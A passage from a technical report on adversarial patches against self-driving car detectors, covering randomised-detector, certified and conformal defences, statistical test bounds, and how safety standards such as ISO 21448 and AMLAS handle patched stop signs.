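Mu didn't test an adaptive attacker. Mu also used patches designed to suppress most detections in the scene, which changes the output a great deal. A patch that hides one distant stop sign changes only a few of the 25,200 boxes. If it hides the sign from the moment the sign comes into view, there is no earlier detection for the output to contradict.

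### Disagreement and sudden disappearances

*AdROD* makes the detector itself a moving target. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes random numbers and generates small changes to the detector's weights. For a layer with weights $\Theta$, the new weights are

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices whose product has the same size as $\Theta$. Generating these narrow matrices instead of complete sets of weights reduces the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. The same random numbers also determine how the system shuffles pixels within 4-by-4 blocks before each new detector processes the image. An attacker may know the whole design, but can't know which detectors the car will generate for the next frame.

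Random weights and shuffling work much better together than apart. SysAdv's success rate on stop signs was 61% with random weights alone, 50% with shuffling alone, and 20% with both. But when the system accepted every box from any of the ten detectors, false boxes accumulated and clean mAP fell from 56% to 42%.

AdROD-I, the version that runs continuously, solves this by using disagreement among its random detectors. A patch tends to fool only some of them, whereas they tend to agree about an ordinary false box. The system keeps every box that scores at least 0.5, plus any lower-scoring box among the ten candidates in the frame on which the detectors disagree most. This rule brought clean mAP back to 54% without making the attack more successful.

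AdROD-II saves computation by generating random detectors only after a tracked object vanishes abruptly. An object that is receding or passing behind something usually shrinks first. If an object disappears without shrinking and stays missing for three frames, the system generates random detectors one at a time until one finds it. Without an attack, AdROD-II adds about 3% to processing time. Under attack, it averaged 13.9 frames a second on an embedded computer, compared with 5.4 for AdROD-I.

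In the outdoor test of a printed patch, average attack success was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II. Both versions performed much worse in a test with another team's vehicle and a wide-angle camera, missing the sign in 22% to 34% of frames with one patch and 31% to 34% with the other. The published rates correspond exactly to counts out of 32 and 29 frames, so the samples may have been very small.

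In the closed-loop simulation, neither AdROD-I nor AdROD-II missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I missed none even when detection ran at 5 frames a second, which is about the embedded computer's frame rate. AdROD-II missed a few stops, and more when detection ran at 5 to 10 frames a second, because it had too few frames to establish a track before the patch took effect. These speeds are all below the 35 mph (56 km/h) at which the simulated car in Wang and colleagues' tests was easiest to attack.

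The team tested adaptive attackers on AdROD-I only. An attacker who could generate detectors from the same hypernetwork, but didn't know the random numbers in use, raised the success rate from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. Adding a penalty for disagreement to evade the system's selection rule didn't help the attacker. This is better evidence than most defences have. However, when the attacker optimised against ten random detectors instead of two, the patch succeeded in only 22% to 33% of trials even on the undefended detector. The optimisation method had difficulty producing any strong patch, and a more capable method might succeed more often.

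AdROD-II activates only after the system has tracked the sign, a weakness that these tests don't cover. *AdROD* acknowledges this, suggests running the random detectors periodically as a fallback, and argues that continuously suppressing detection is difficult in practice. But in Wang and colleagues' footage, the SysAdv patch hid the sign from YOLOv5 in almost every frame beyond 20 metres. A car at 35 mph might not start tracking the sign until it is too late to brake.

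### Maps, lidar and radar

A car with a stored map of stop signs can stop at a sign that its camera misses. If ordinary errors make the map and the camera each miss one sign in 100, and those errors are independent, both will miss the same sign once in 10,000. An attacker can break that independence by choosing a sign that the map lacks.

Lidar offers similar protection for parked cars, but the protection depends on how the system combines lidar and camera data. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the system merges their results. In feature-level fusion, a single network combines intermediate data from both sensors before deciding what is there. Feature-level fusion is usually more accurate, but false information from the camera can spread into the joint result.

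Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six camera-lidar fusion models through the camera alone. They first found which parts of the image most affected the detection scores. In some models only the area around each object mattered, while in others the background mattered too. Patches on target objects lowered the average detection score, which also included one camera-only model, from 0.728 to 0.156. In two background-sensitive models, a patch on the scenery reduced mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 by causing the models to miss nearby objects.

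Cheng and colleagues optimised the patches against each model, so their attack is an adaptive test of fusion as a defence. The models still failed to detect objects even though the lidar data was intact. The attack focused on models that combine camera and lidar data early, so the results are weaker evidence about a system like Autoware, which also sends raw obstacle points to the planner. A cross-sensor check such as RACF's distance correction likewise needs the lidar reading to stay separate from the camera's.

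Radar has a different problem with parked cars. It measures how quickly the distance to an object is changing, which for anything stationary is the moving car's own speed, so a stopped car gives the same reading as a bridge, a roadside sign or a drain cover. Many car radars also have coarse angular resolution, so the software can't always tell whether a distant return comes from the lane ahead or from above it. Braking for all such returns would cause constant false alarms, so the software may discard them. InsideEVs makes the stronger claim that most driver-assistance systems ignore stationary objects.

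Ford's 62 mph cutoff for stationary objects comes from the same problem. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), the cars' separate pre-collision system, which also uses radar and cameras, didn't brake in either fatal crash. If software acts on a stationary radar return only when the camera confirms a vehicle, a patch that keeps the camera from detecting the vehicle also makes the software ignore the radar return.

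### A falling score as an alarm

A detector already outputs confidence scores, so a system could treat an unusually low one as a sign of attack. But a car on the road doesn't have a score for the same sign without the patch, so it has to estimate what the score should be at that distance and in that weather.

Suppose scores vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the earlier calculations, and the system raises an alarm when a sign scores below 0.60 in three frames in a row. If frames are independent, a patched sign with a mean score of 0.60 triggers the alarm in more than 99% of 60-frame approaches, and a clean sign with a mean of 0.85 triggers it in about one in 70,000.

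If rain lowers the clean sign's mean score to 0.70, the false-alarm rate rises to 18%. Even in dry weather, the rate is just under 3% if the scores in consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.8, because low scores then come in runs. At that rate, a car that passes 20 stop signs a day would have a false alarm about every two days. If one sign in 100,000 carried a patch, only about one alarm in 3,000 would be genuine.

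The means here are illustrative, but real scores vary by similar amounts. On the QCar, distance alone changed the clean sign's score by up to 0.19. A passing lorry or an overhanging branch can lower it further. *AdROD* found that attacked objects and ordinary false boxes both tend to have low scores, so its alarm uses disagreement between detectors instead.

A score alarm also fails against the most effective patches, because the detector never produces a box for the sign and so there is no score to fall. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) addresses this problem for ordinary missed signs. When a detector misses a sign, its internal layers often still respond at the sign's location, so a second classifier checks those responses in places where the detector reported nothing. However, the SIB attack works partly by disturbing a detector's internal layers, and an attacker who knew about the classifier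 could target the same responses.

### What the vehicle should do on an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how often the alarm is wrong. Running more detectors on a few frames takes little compute, so a vehicle can do it many times an hour, but it can't safely make emergency stops that often because each false alarm could lead to a rear-end crash.

If the system has tracked a stop sign and then loses it, the planner can keep the stop point. If lidar detects a solid object in the lane that the camera doesn't label as a car, the planner can still brake.

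When the evidence is weaker, slowing down gives the system time to collect more. Suppose an alarm comes 40 metres before a possible stop line, with the car at 35 mph. If the car brakes gently, at 3.4 m/s², it reaches 25 mph after 1.3 seconds and about 18 metres. In that time the system captures 26 more frames at 20 frames a second, and the car can still stop gently in the remaining 22 metres. If the alarm was false, the car loses a few seconds.

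AdROD-II would need a response of this kind. If it fails to recover a lost object for long enough, it issues a warning and switches off the extra detectors to save computation. The warning may mean that the object was never real or that the patch is still hiding a real object despite the defence. In the second case, the car is approaching the hidden object with its defence off.

Handing control to the driver is rarely realistic at these distances. A car travelling at 35 mph, 45 metres from a stop line, has to start braking hard within 1.6 seconds. For a parked car 80 metres away, the limit is 3.8 seconds. A driver who is already watching the road might react in time in either case, but NTSB investigators found that the driver-monitoring systems in the fatal BlueCruise crashes were ineffective at detecting distraction. The systems missed glances away from the road and couldn't distinguish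 a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

Drivers can also switch off Ford's automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise hands-free. The NTSB has recommended that Ford design new vehicles so that emergency braking is always on when BlueCruise is.

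## Proofs and statistical bounds on missed detections

The defences described so far have only been tested, so a patch that nobody has tried yet could still beat them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a stated size can hide a given object in a given photograph. Other guarantees are statistical. A conformal method uses data to set the detection threshold so that the average miss rate on new signs stays below a chosen limit, and a long series of successful test approaches to signs puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Both statistical guarantees assume that future signs resemble those in the sample, so unlike the proof, they don't cover every pattern an attacker might print.

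### Certified defences for detectors

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where objects are from small windows of the image, each 33 pixels square. A patch can affect only the windows it overlaps. The system also sets negative evidence to zero, so an attacker can at most cancel what those windows contribute. If the other windows still indicate an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alert.

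DetectorGuard guarantees either a box on part of the object or an alert. Xiang and Mittal tested it on KITTI, a set of driving images, with one patch covering about 0.6% of the image. When the patch could be anywhere on the object, the guarantee held for 2.1% of objects. Adding DetectorGuard to YOLOv4 lowered average precision on clean images from 93.1% to 92.4%. It also raised false alerts on 1.7% of clean images, or about one every three seconds at 20 frames a second.

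*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) replaced the alert with a detection. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced, across the image. For each line, it blacks out first one side of the image and then the other, which gives 120 masked images. It runs an ordinary detector on all of them and on the original.

If an image contains one patch, any line that doesn't cross the patch has all of it on one side. Blacking out that side removes all the attacker's pixels, so the detector's output is the same as for the clean photograph with that side blacked out. If the detector finds the object in the visible part of the clean photograph, it will also find it there in the patched one, whatever the patch's pattern. The method works without information about the patch's size, shape or position.

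The masked images produce many duplicate boxes, and an attacker could try to exploit the clean-up. The system deletes a masked-image box if a box from the original image covers more than 60% of it. The attacker may control the boxes on the original image, so the proof has to show that every deletion leaves some box on the object. Let $b$ be the masked-image box, $g$ the object's true box and $\tau$ the 60% limit. A box that deletes $b$ covers more than $\tau|b|$ of its area, and at most $|b \setminus g|$ of that lies outside the object. The box that remains therefore covers more than this share of the object:

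$$\frac{\tau|b| - |b \setminus g|}{|g|}$$

If $b$ covers half the object and doesn't extend beyond it, the remaining box covers more than 30% of the object. The system then merges groups of remaining boxes into larger ones, which can't reduce the coverage.

To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues check every possible patch position. For each one, there must be a mask that covers the patch and still leaves a box for which this share is above zero. The table gives their results on KITTI for one square patch covering 1% of the image, with the detector set to find 80% of objects in clean images:

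| Defence | Clean average precision | Certified, patch on object | Certified, patch close by | Certified, patch far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | none | none | none |
| DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 0.7% | 8.3% | 24.2% |
| ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 10.3% | 48.9% | 82.3% |

The relevant figure for a patch on a sign or a parked car is 10.3%. On COCO it was 15.5%, and clean average precision fell by 1.0 point. On VOC, a similar collection of photographs, it was 18.0%, and clean average precision fell by 1.4 points.

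The proof also guarantees less than an ordinary detection, because the box only has to touch the object. When Xiang and colleagues averaged over stricter requirements on VOC, the certified share for patches on the object fell from 18.0% to 4.35%. They suggest that touching the object could be good enough for traffic signs but not for a robot that must steer around large obstacles. A box covering the whole image would satisfy the proof, but a planner couldn't use it to estimate the distance to a parked car.

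The patch size makes these figures hard to apply to distant signs. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a patch covering 1% is 144 pixels square, while a stop sign 20 metres away is about 63 pixels wide. The allowed patch could cover the whole sign, leaving nothing for any camera-based defence to detect. A real sticker would be smaller, so ObjectSeeker might do better than the published figure suggests. But its vertical lines would be 62 pixels apart, so typically only one would cross the sign at 20 metres, and at 45 metres often none would. A line that misses the sign doesn't help, because masking one side hides the whole sign and masking the other leaves the patch in view.

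ObjectSeeker is also slow. With only 10 lines in each direction, it took 0.77 seconds per image on one graphics processor. A car at 35 mph travels 12 metres in that time. Using eight processors and smaller images reduced the processing time to 0.04 seconds per image.

The main proof assumes a single patch, so it would not apply to the pair of stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign in 2018, unless one allowed patch could cover both. Xiang and colleagues tried a version for two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, by combining masks in pairs. It certified 5.1% of objects in 200 VOC photographs when the patches could be on the object, but the researchers checked only a small sample of the possible pairs of positions. *DisPatch* (2025) found that ObjectSeeker's performance fell significantly on images with several patches.

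### Newer proofs, mostly for classifiers

Several later certified defences protect classifiers instead of detectors. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies the list of object types in an image by treating each type as a separate yes-or-no question. This could establish that a photograph contains a stop sign, but it gives no bounding box. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies that the system will detect any harmful patched version of an image, which is closer to DetectorGuard's alert than to a correct answer.

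*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies an existing defence, PatchCleanser, to cropped images of German traffic signs. The system covers part of the image with each of 36 masks in turn and compares the resulting labels. If all 36 agree, it accepts that label. If they disagree, it takes each masked image that received a minority label and tries adding every second mask in turn. If one of these images keeps its label throughout, the system accepts that label. Otherwise, it accepts the majority label.

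To certify an image, a tester applies each of the 666 single masks and pairs of masks to the clean version. If the label is correct every time, no allowed patch can change the final answer. At least one mask always covers the whole patch, and the label then stays correct when any second mask is added. If a different first mask gives a wrong label, one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct label, so the defense rejects the wrong one.

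With an ordinary classifier, the defence certified only 4.8% of 2,000 test images, because a mask over the centre of a sign can hide the symbol that identifies it. Training the classifier on masked signs raised the certified share to 60.0%. Accuracy on clean images was 93.7% with the defence, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary classifier without it.

This is a large improvement, but the patch was small, covering 2.4% of the cropped image. The patches in Zhao and colleagues' attack covered 20% to 25% of the sign. The proof also applies to an already cropped image of the sign, so a detector has to find the sign first.

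Researchers can also try to verify a detector mathematically without adding masks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a test in which software has to prove that at least one box on an object stays above a set threshold under any bounded change to the image. This is almost the property a stop-sign detector needs, but the network tested is a much-reduced YOLOv2. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives its input size as 52 by 52 pixels. If a 1,920-pixel-wide camera image were shrunk to that width, a stop sign 20 metres away would be less than two pixels wide.

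### Thresholds set from data

Conformal methods leave the detector unchanged and use a sample of labelled objects to choose its confidence threshold. Suppose an engineer photographs 1,000 different stop signs and records the detector's highest score for each, or zero if the detector draws no box. The engineer sets the threshold at the 10th lowest score.

A new sign from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it ranks among the lowest 10, which has a probability of 10/1,001, or just under 1%. This holds for any score distribution and any detector, as long as the signs are exchangeable, meaning that the new sign is no more likely than any of the others to have a low score.

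Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, use a more general version called conformal risk control. Applied to missed objects, it picks the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \leq \alpha$$

Here $n$ is the number of calibration images, $L_i$ is the share of objects missed in image $i$, and $\alpha$ is the chosen limit. The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new image. In the stop-sign example, nine calibration signs score below the threshold, so the left side is again 10/1,001.

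The 1% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of the 1,000 signs. The true miss rate would exceed 1% for about 46% of such samples. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, an engineer would have to use the fifth lowest score instead of the 10th. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, called the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm.

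Sometimes no threshold is low enough to meet the limit. If 10 or more of the 1,000 signs have no box at all, the engineer can't reach 1%. In Taylor and colleagues' tests on road users, so many objects never had a matching box that even a 10% limit was impossible.

Those tests also show that ordinary conditions can break the guarantee. A threshold calibrated on clear days to keep the miss rate at or below 20% led to miss rates of 28% to 36% at night. A single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds restored the 20% limit, but to use them a car must identify the weather, and Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators couldn't reliably detect fog.

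A patch violates exchangeability because the attacker designs it to lower the score. In the earlier example, clean signs have a mean score of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The 10th lowest of 1,000 such scores is about 0.62, and the conformal method uses it as the detection threshold. If a patch lowers a sign's mean score to 0.60 with the same standard deviation, the detector misses the sign in about 57% of frames, while the 1% guarantee for clean signs still holds. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, it would miss the sign in only 16%. The conformal method causes more misses here because clean signs score high enough to allow a higher threshold.

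The engineer could calibrate on patched signs instead. If the mean detection score for these signs is 0.45, a 1% limit on missed detections requires a threshold of about 0.22. The guarantee would cover new signs with patches drawn from the same collection, but not signs with a stronger patch made by an attacker.

The formula doesn't limit false detections. At 20 frames a second, even the 20% limit in Taylor and colleagues' night-time tests would leave the tracker with between 860 and 2,340 false boxes to reject every second. A stricter limit would require a lower threshold, if one exists, and could only increase that number.

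### Counting approaches without a failure

A carmaker can also test the whole vehicle and count failed stops. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent approaches is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails on no more than one approach in 100,000, a carmaker needs about 300,000 approaches without a failure. This figure is 100,000 times the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996). One test car making an approach every minute, day and night, would take about seven months. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 approaches.

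Even at a miss rate of one in 100,000, a million cars that each passed 20 stop signs a day would miss 200 of them daily.

A bound on failed stops should be based on the number of approaches rather than the number of frames, because the frames within an approach show the same sign in almost the same conditions. A car at 35 mph with hard braking gets 31 useful frames per approach, so 9,700 approaches yield about 300,000 frames. If the correlation between successive frames is 0.8, as in the earlier illustration, the 31 frames from one approach give about as much information on the average miss rate as four independent ones. A car can also miss the sign in several frames and still stop, so the frame miss rate is not the rate of failed stops. If the car stops in all 9,700 approaches, the results support a bound of about one failed stop in 3,200 approaches.

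Whole approaches can be dependent too. Suppose a carmaker drives past each of 100 signs 3,000 times, and whether the car stops depends only on the sign. The 300,000 approaches then amount to 100 trials, and the bound is 3%. Varying the weather and time of day would add some information.

Attackers cause a worse problem because they don't choose patterns at random. They optimise them, discard the ones that fail and print the best. Morgulis and colleagues, for example, screened about 1,500 designs before choosing which to print. If one in a million printable patterns would hide a sign from a particular car, a test of 300,000 randomly chosen patterns has a 74% chance of finding none of them. The carmaker could then correctly conclude that at most about one random pattern in 100,000 works. But once an attacker has found a pattern that works, it may work on nearly every approach by every car with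 the same software.

A carmaker can make its own optimised patches and count test approaches to them. The 3/n bound then applies to patches made by that team with those methods. It doesn't measure how much more effective another team's patches might be, or how often anyone will attack a sign.

### From one frame to a whole approach

Even without an attacker, a bound on missed frames doesn't directly give a bound on missed stops. Suppose a conformal threshold keeps the average miss rate for clean signs at 1% throughout the critical range, and the tracker needs four detections in a row to form a track. If frames are independent, the chance that no track forms in 31 frames is less than one in a trillion.

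Without that assumption, the guarantee is much weaker. Preventing four consecutive detections in 31 frames takes at least seven misses. The average is 0.31 misses per approach, so at most 0.31/7, or 4.4%, of approaches can have seven or more. That is the best bound available from the 1% miss rate alone. Reaching 4.4% would require misses at exactly regular intervals, which is unlikely. But failure on 1% of approaches is entirely possible, because the detector could miss one sign in 100 in every frame and never miss the others.

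An engineer can avoid this problem by calibrating on whole approaches instead of frames. For each of 1,000 recorded approaches, the engineer would find the highest confidence threshold at which the tracker still opens a track before the braking point, then set the detector's threshold to the 10th lowest of these values. The average failure rate for new approaches would be at most 1%, however the missed frames cluster within an approach. But a limit of one in 100,000 would need at least 99,999 recorded approaches, because the bound from n approaches can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). The guarantee would still not cover patches unlike those in the recordings.

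Certified defences don't have that last weakness, but their proofs are harder to extend to a whole approach. The engineer would have to certify the sign in four consecutive frames before the braking point. If each of 31 useful frames had an independent 10.3% chance of certification, only about 0.3% of approaches would include such a run. Certified frames would probably cluster, which would make runs more common. But Xiang and colleagues found that larger objects are easier to certify, so the runs would tend to come when the car is close to the sign and may no longer be able to stop.

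The car could still detect the sign on the other 99.7% of approaches, because a detection can be correct in an uncertified frame. Single-frame proofs are also conservative for video, because they allow for a different worst-case pattern in every frame, while a printed patch keeps the same pattern throughout. A proof that assumed a fixed pattern might cover many more approaches. *CertMask* (2025), another certified masking defence, lists video as future work.

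A car on the road can't check whether its current view is certified, because the check requires a clean image and the sign's true position. The published percentages describe objects in test photographs, so applying them to new signs requires another statistical inference. An attacker can also look for a sign that the proof doesn't cover.

Engineers also have to decide what to prove. *VerifIoU* (2024), which presents a way to verify runway detectors, leaves open the distance at which detection should be stable and the threshold to use. For a stop sign at 35 mph, the earlier calculations suggest that the tracker must get four detections in a row somewhere between 45 and 20 metres from the sign, with any allowed patch on it. Nobody appears to have proved this for a full-size detector. With such a proof, the carmaker would still have to show that the planner keeps the stop point and that the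 brakes act in time.

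## Safety cases, standards and regulation

A proof or a test result covers one property of a perception system under stated conditions. To claim that a whole vehicle is safe enough, a carmaker has to combine many such results into an argument called a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for a car with lidar and a stored map therefore doesn't apply to a camera-only car, even if both use the same detector.

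A safety case starts with a top-level claim such as "the car stops at stop signs on city streets at up to 35 mph". Engineers split it into smaller claims until a test, an analysis or a proof can support each one directly, and they write down their assumptions. If they assume that signs are in normal condition, the case excludes every patched sign, even though the rest of the argument can still be valid.

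### A gap between two standards

Five standards bear on this argument, and each answers a different question:

| Standard | Question |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Could a fault in the car's electronics or software cause harm? |
| ISO 21448 | Could the car cause harm with no fault, because it doesn't perform well enough? |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Could someone attack the car's electronic systems? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Is a machine-learning component safe enough for its job in the car? |
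| UL 4600 | Is the safety case for an autonomous vehicle complete and well supported? |

A patch on a stop sign causes no fault in the detector, so ISO 26262 doesn't cover it. The detector works as trained, but its performance is inadequate for that sign. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of weakness, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that the standard covers foreseeable misuse and explicitly excludes attacks. A missed detection is therefore an ISO 21448 problem if a child has covered the sign with football stickers, but a security problem if someone has printed an optimised pattern with the same effect.

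The security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, doesn't fit well either. It covers the engineering of a car's electrical and electronic systems, but an attacker can use a patch without accessing the car's ports, networks or software. Gao's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, finds the standard's treatment of attacks on perception too general. The people needed to address the problem may also work in different departments. Safety engineers know the braking distances and miss rates, security engineers know what attackers can do, and each group could reasonably assume that the other is handling patches.

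ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the newest of the standards for road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it together with ISO 26262 to a battery monitor and notes that a system with complex sensors would also need ISO 21448. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers following ISO/PAS 8800 derive a component's requirements from several sources, including the safety requirements passed down to it, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses that emerge in use. Engineers could include patched signs in the definition of possible inputs. If they don't, and no requirement passed down to the component covers patched signs, it can meet all its requirements without being tested on them.

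### AMLAS and SMIRK, stage by stage

Engineers use AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, to build the safety case for one machine-learning component. It has six stages, each ending in a written argument, and produces 34 documents in all. Borg and colleagues applied it to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that they built in a driving simulator. They believe theirs was the first complete use of AMLAS by a team that didn't include its inventors.

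SMIRK acts when its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision. A YOLOv5 detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether the object resembles the training data. It does this with a neural network that reconstructs the image, and does so poorly when the object is unfamiliar. The car brakes only if the object passes both checks. The team limited the operating conditions to a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

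In stage 1, before choosing any metric, engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component has to meet. Other sensors or a driver can reduce what is required of it, although AMLAS warns engineers to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much. SMIRK has to brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. Its developers rated a missed pedestrian as a more severe hazard than needless braking, but judged that a driver could still brake for the pedestrian and could do almost nothing about needless braking.

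Stage 2 turns this into requirements that engineers can measure. Under AMLAS, they must always set performance and robustness requirements, but can include a security requirement only if it affects how safety-critical the component's output is. A patch that hides a stop sign clearly meets that condition, so a carmaker can include patches under AMLAS but doesn't have to. One of SMIRK's robustness requirements is to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. Read literally, that includes a person in a T-shirt designed to fool the detector, a case the team didn't test.

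Stage 3 covers data, which has to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. They had only eight pedestrian figures, so they used different figures for development, internal testing and final verification. In stage 4, they trained the detector and set its detection threshold at 0.448 to keep false positives under their limit on the development data. That threshold then determined the miss rate.

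In stage 5, people who didn't develop the model test it on data that the developers haven't seen. AMLAS also accepts mathematical proof here, but warns that a proof about tiny pixel changes reveals little about how a detector copes with rain. For SMIRK, a separate company tested the detector on 208,884 images:

| Requirement | Limit as written | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
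| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK does not meet all its requirements as written, with or without its safety cage. The detector alone produces too many false positives, and with the safety cage it produces too many runs of misses. Borg and colleagues conclude that the version with the safety cage met every requirement, but their results table uses a limit of 3% for the last one, while the requirement itself allows only 1%.

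Over all distances, the cage raised the number of missed frames by 2,762, and 2,546 of those showed the only male figure in the verification data, a construction worker. The development data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the cage presumably rejected the worker because he looked unlike them.

A system that ignores unfamiliar-looking objects avoids some false alarms, but a patch that makes a real object look strange could then cause the system to ignore it even if the detector still finds it. SMIRK also never reconsiders an object that the cage has rejected, so one bad frame could be enough to make it miss a pedestrian, whatever later frames show. Spatial memorisation, by contrast, lets a system retain a stop sign that it has detected in only one frame.

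Stage 6 tests the component inside the whole system. SMIRK started braking at once in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a simple shape, but it still hit the pedestrian twice. In one of those runs, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. The run counts as a pass because the test only required the car to start braking. SMIRK also passed 25 repeats with slightly varied settings, making 50 passes in total. The team chose the scenarios to cover combinations of distance, speed and direction, so the passes don't support the upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate that a random sample would.

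Borg and colleagues are open about most of the gaps. They tested SMIRK only in simulation and warn against using it in a real vehicle. The simulated world contains almost nothing except the object under test, so the detector had little chance to make false detections. The safety cage was unreliable at close range, and the team switched it off within 10 metres. The detector missed 16% of pedestrians who were partly outside the image, and the cage raised this to 22%. The safety case leaves out attacks because ISO 21448 does, though the team planned to use SMIRK to study them later.

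### A worked requirement for a stop sign

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for its components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. AMLAS also takes the acceptable risk as an input, and suggests basing it on existing systems, standards, or the views of experts and users.

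Suppose the maker of a camera-only car with no map will tolerate 10 missed stops in a million approaches. It might allow five for ordinary perception failures, one for patches, and four for everything else, including planning and braking. These numbers are illustrative.

The next step is to find how far from the sign the car must already be tracking it. With hard braking and a quarter-second delay, the car needs about 24 metres to stop from 35 mph, rounded up here to 25. If the detector can first find a sign without a patch at 45 metres, the camera captures about 25 frames before the car is 25 metres away.

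A tracker that needs four detections in a row can still open a track if the detector misses the sign in the first 21 frames and finds it in the next four, so the longest tolerable run of misses is about one second. Limiting the length of that run isn't enough, because six misses, one in every fourth frame, would also prevent a track from opening in those 25 frames. SMIRK's five-frame rule prevents this by allowing no more than one miss in any five consecutive frames, which guarantees four detections in a row within the first eight.

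Once the track exists, Apollo's rule of deleting it after six straight misses leaves room for only five, or a quarter of a second. It is simpler to require the planner to remember the stop. The requirement could then read:

> At speeds up to 35 mph, the system shall have a track on the stop sign at least 25 metres before the stop line, and shall keep the stop point until the car has stopped. It shall fail on no more than five in a million approaches to unaltered signs.

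It also needs a companion that limits false stops per hour, or a car could pass by braking at every junction.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is within the limit of five in a million, the maker needs about 600,000 approaches without a failure. A hundred cars, each making one approach a minute, could complete these in just over four days, but they would need many different signs in different weather. Replaying recorded approaches through the real tracker is cheaper and preserves how misses cluster. The maker would still need to test some full stops in a real car to check the planner and brakes.

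The patch allowance is much harder to test because nobody knows how many signs attackers will patch. If one sign in 100,000 carries a patch, the car meets 10 patched signs in a million approaches and is allowed to fail at one of them. Demonstrating that 10% failure rate takes only 29 successful tests with independently chosen patches. If attackers patch ten times as many signs, the tolerable rate drops to 1% and the number of tests rises to 299. Attackers would also print the designs that work best, not a random selection.

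It therefore makes more sense to require that no patch causes a missed stop than to set a pass rate averaged over patches. The requirement would cover patches up to a stated size, made by a skilled team with full access to the system and its defences. The team would print its patches and drive towards them, and towards plain patches and clean signs, recording every frame between 45 and 25 metres. This wouldn't prove that no patch can cause a missed stop, but it would have exposed the SysAdv patch, which hid the sign from YOLOv5 in over 99% of frames in that range.

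### Why "mean confidence above 0.8" doesn't work

A system can meet a simpler requirement, such as "the mean confidence score for a stop sign shall be above 0.8", and still run the sign. If the tester averages only the frames that have a box, a sign that gets no box until the last five metres and scores 0.95 from there has a mean of 0.95. Counting missed frames as zero helps, but good scores near the sign can still offset misses in the critical range. For example, in an approach of 52 frames, a detector might miss every fourth frame up to the 25-metre point, six in all, and score 0.95 in the rest. The mean is then 0.84, but the car has no track when it needs to brake.

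A safe system can also fail the requirement on mean confidence. A sign that scores 0.64 in every frame passes a threshold of 0.25 every time. The supplier could raise the mean without improving the detector by taking the square root of every score, which turns 0.64 into 0.80, and raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50. The same boxes would pass as before.

### Whether malicious signs need their own requirement

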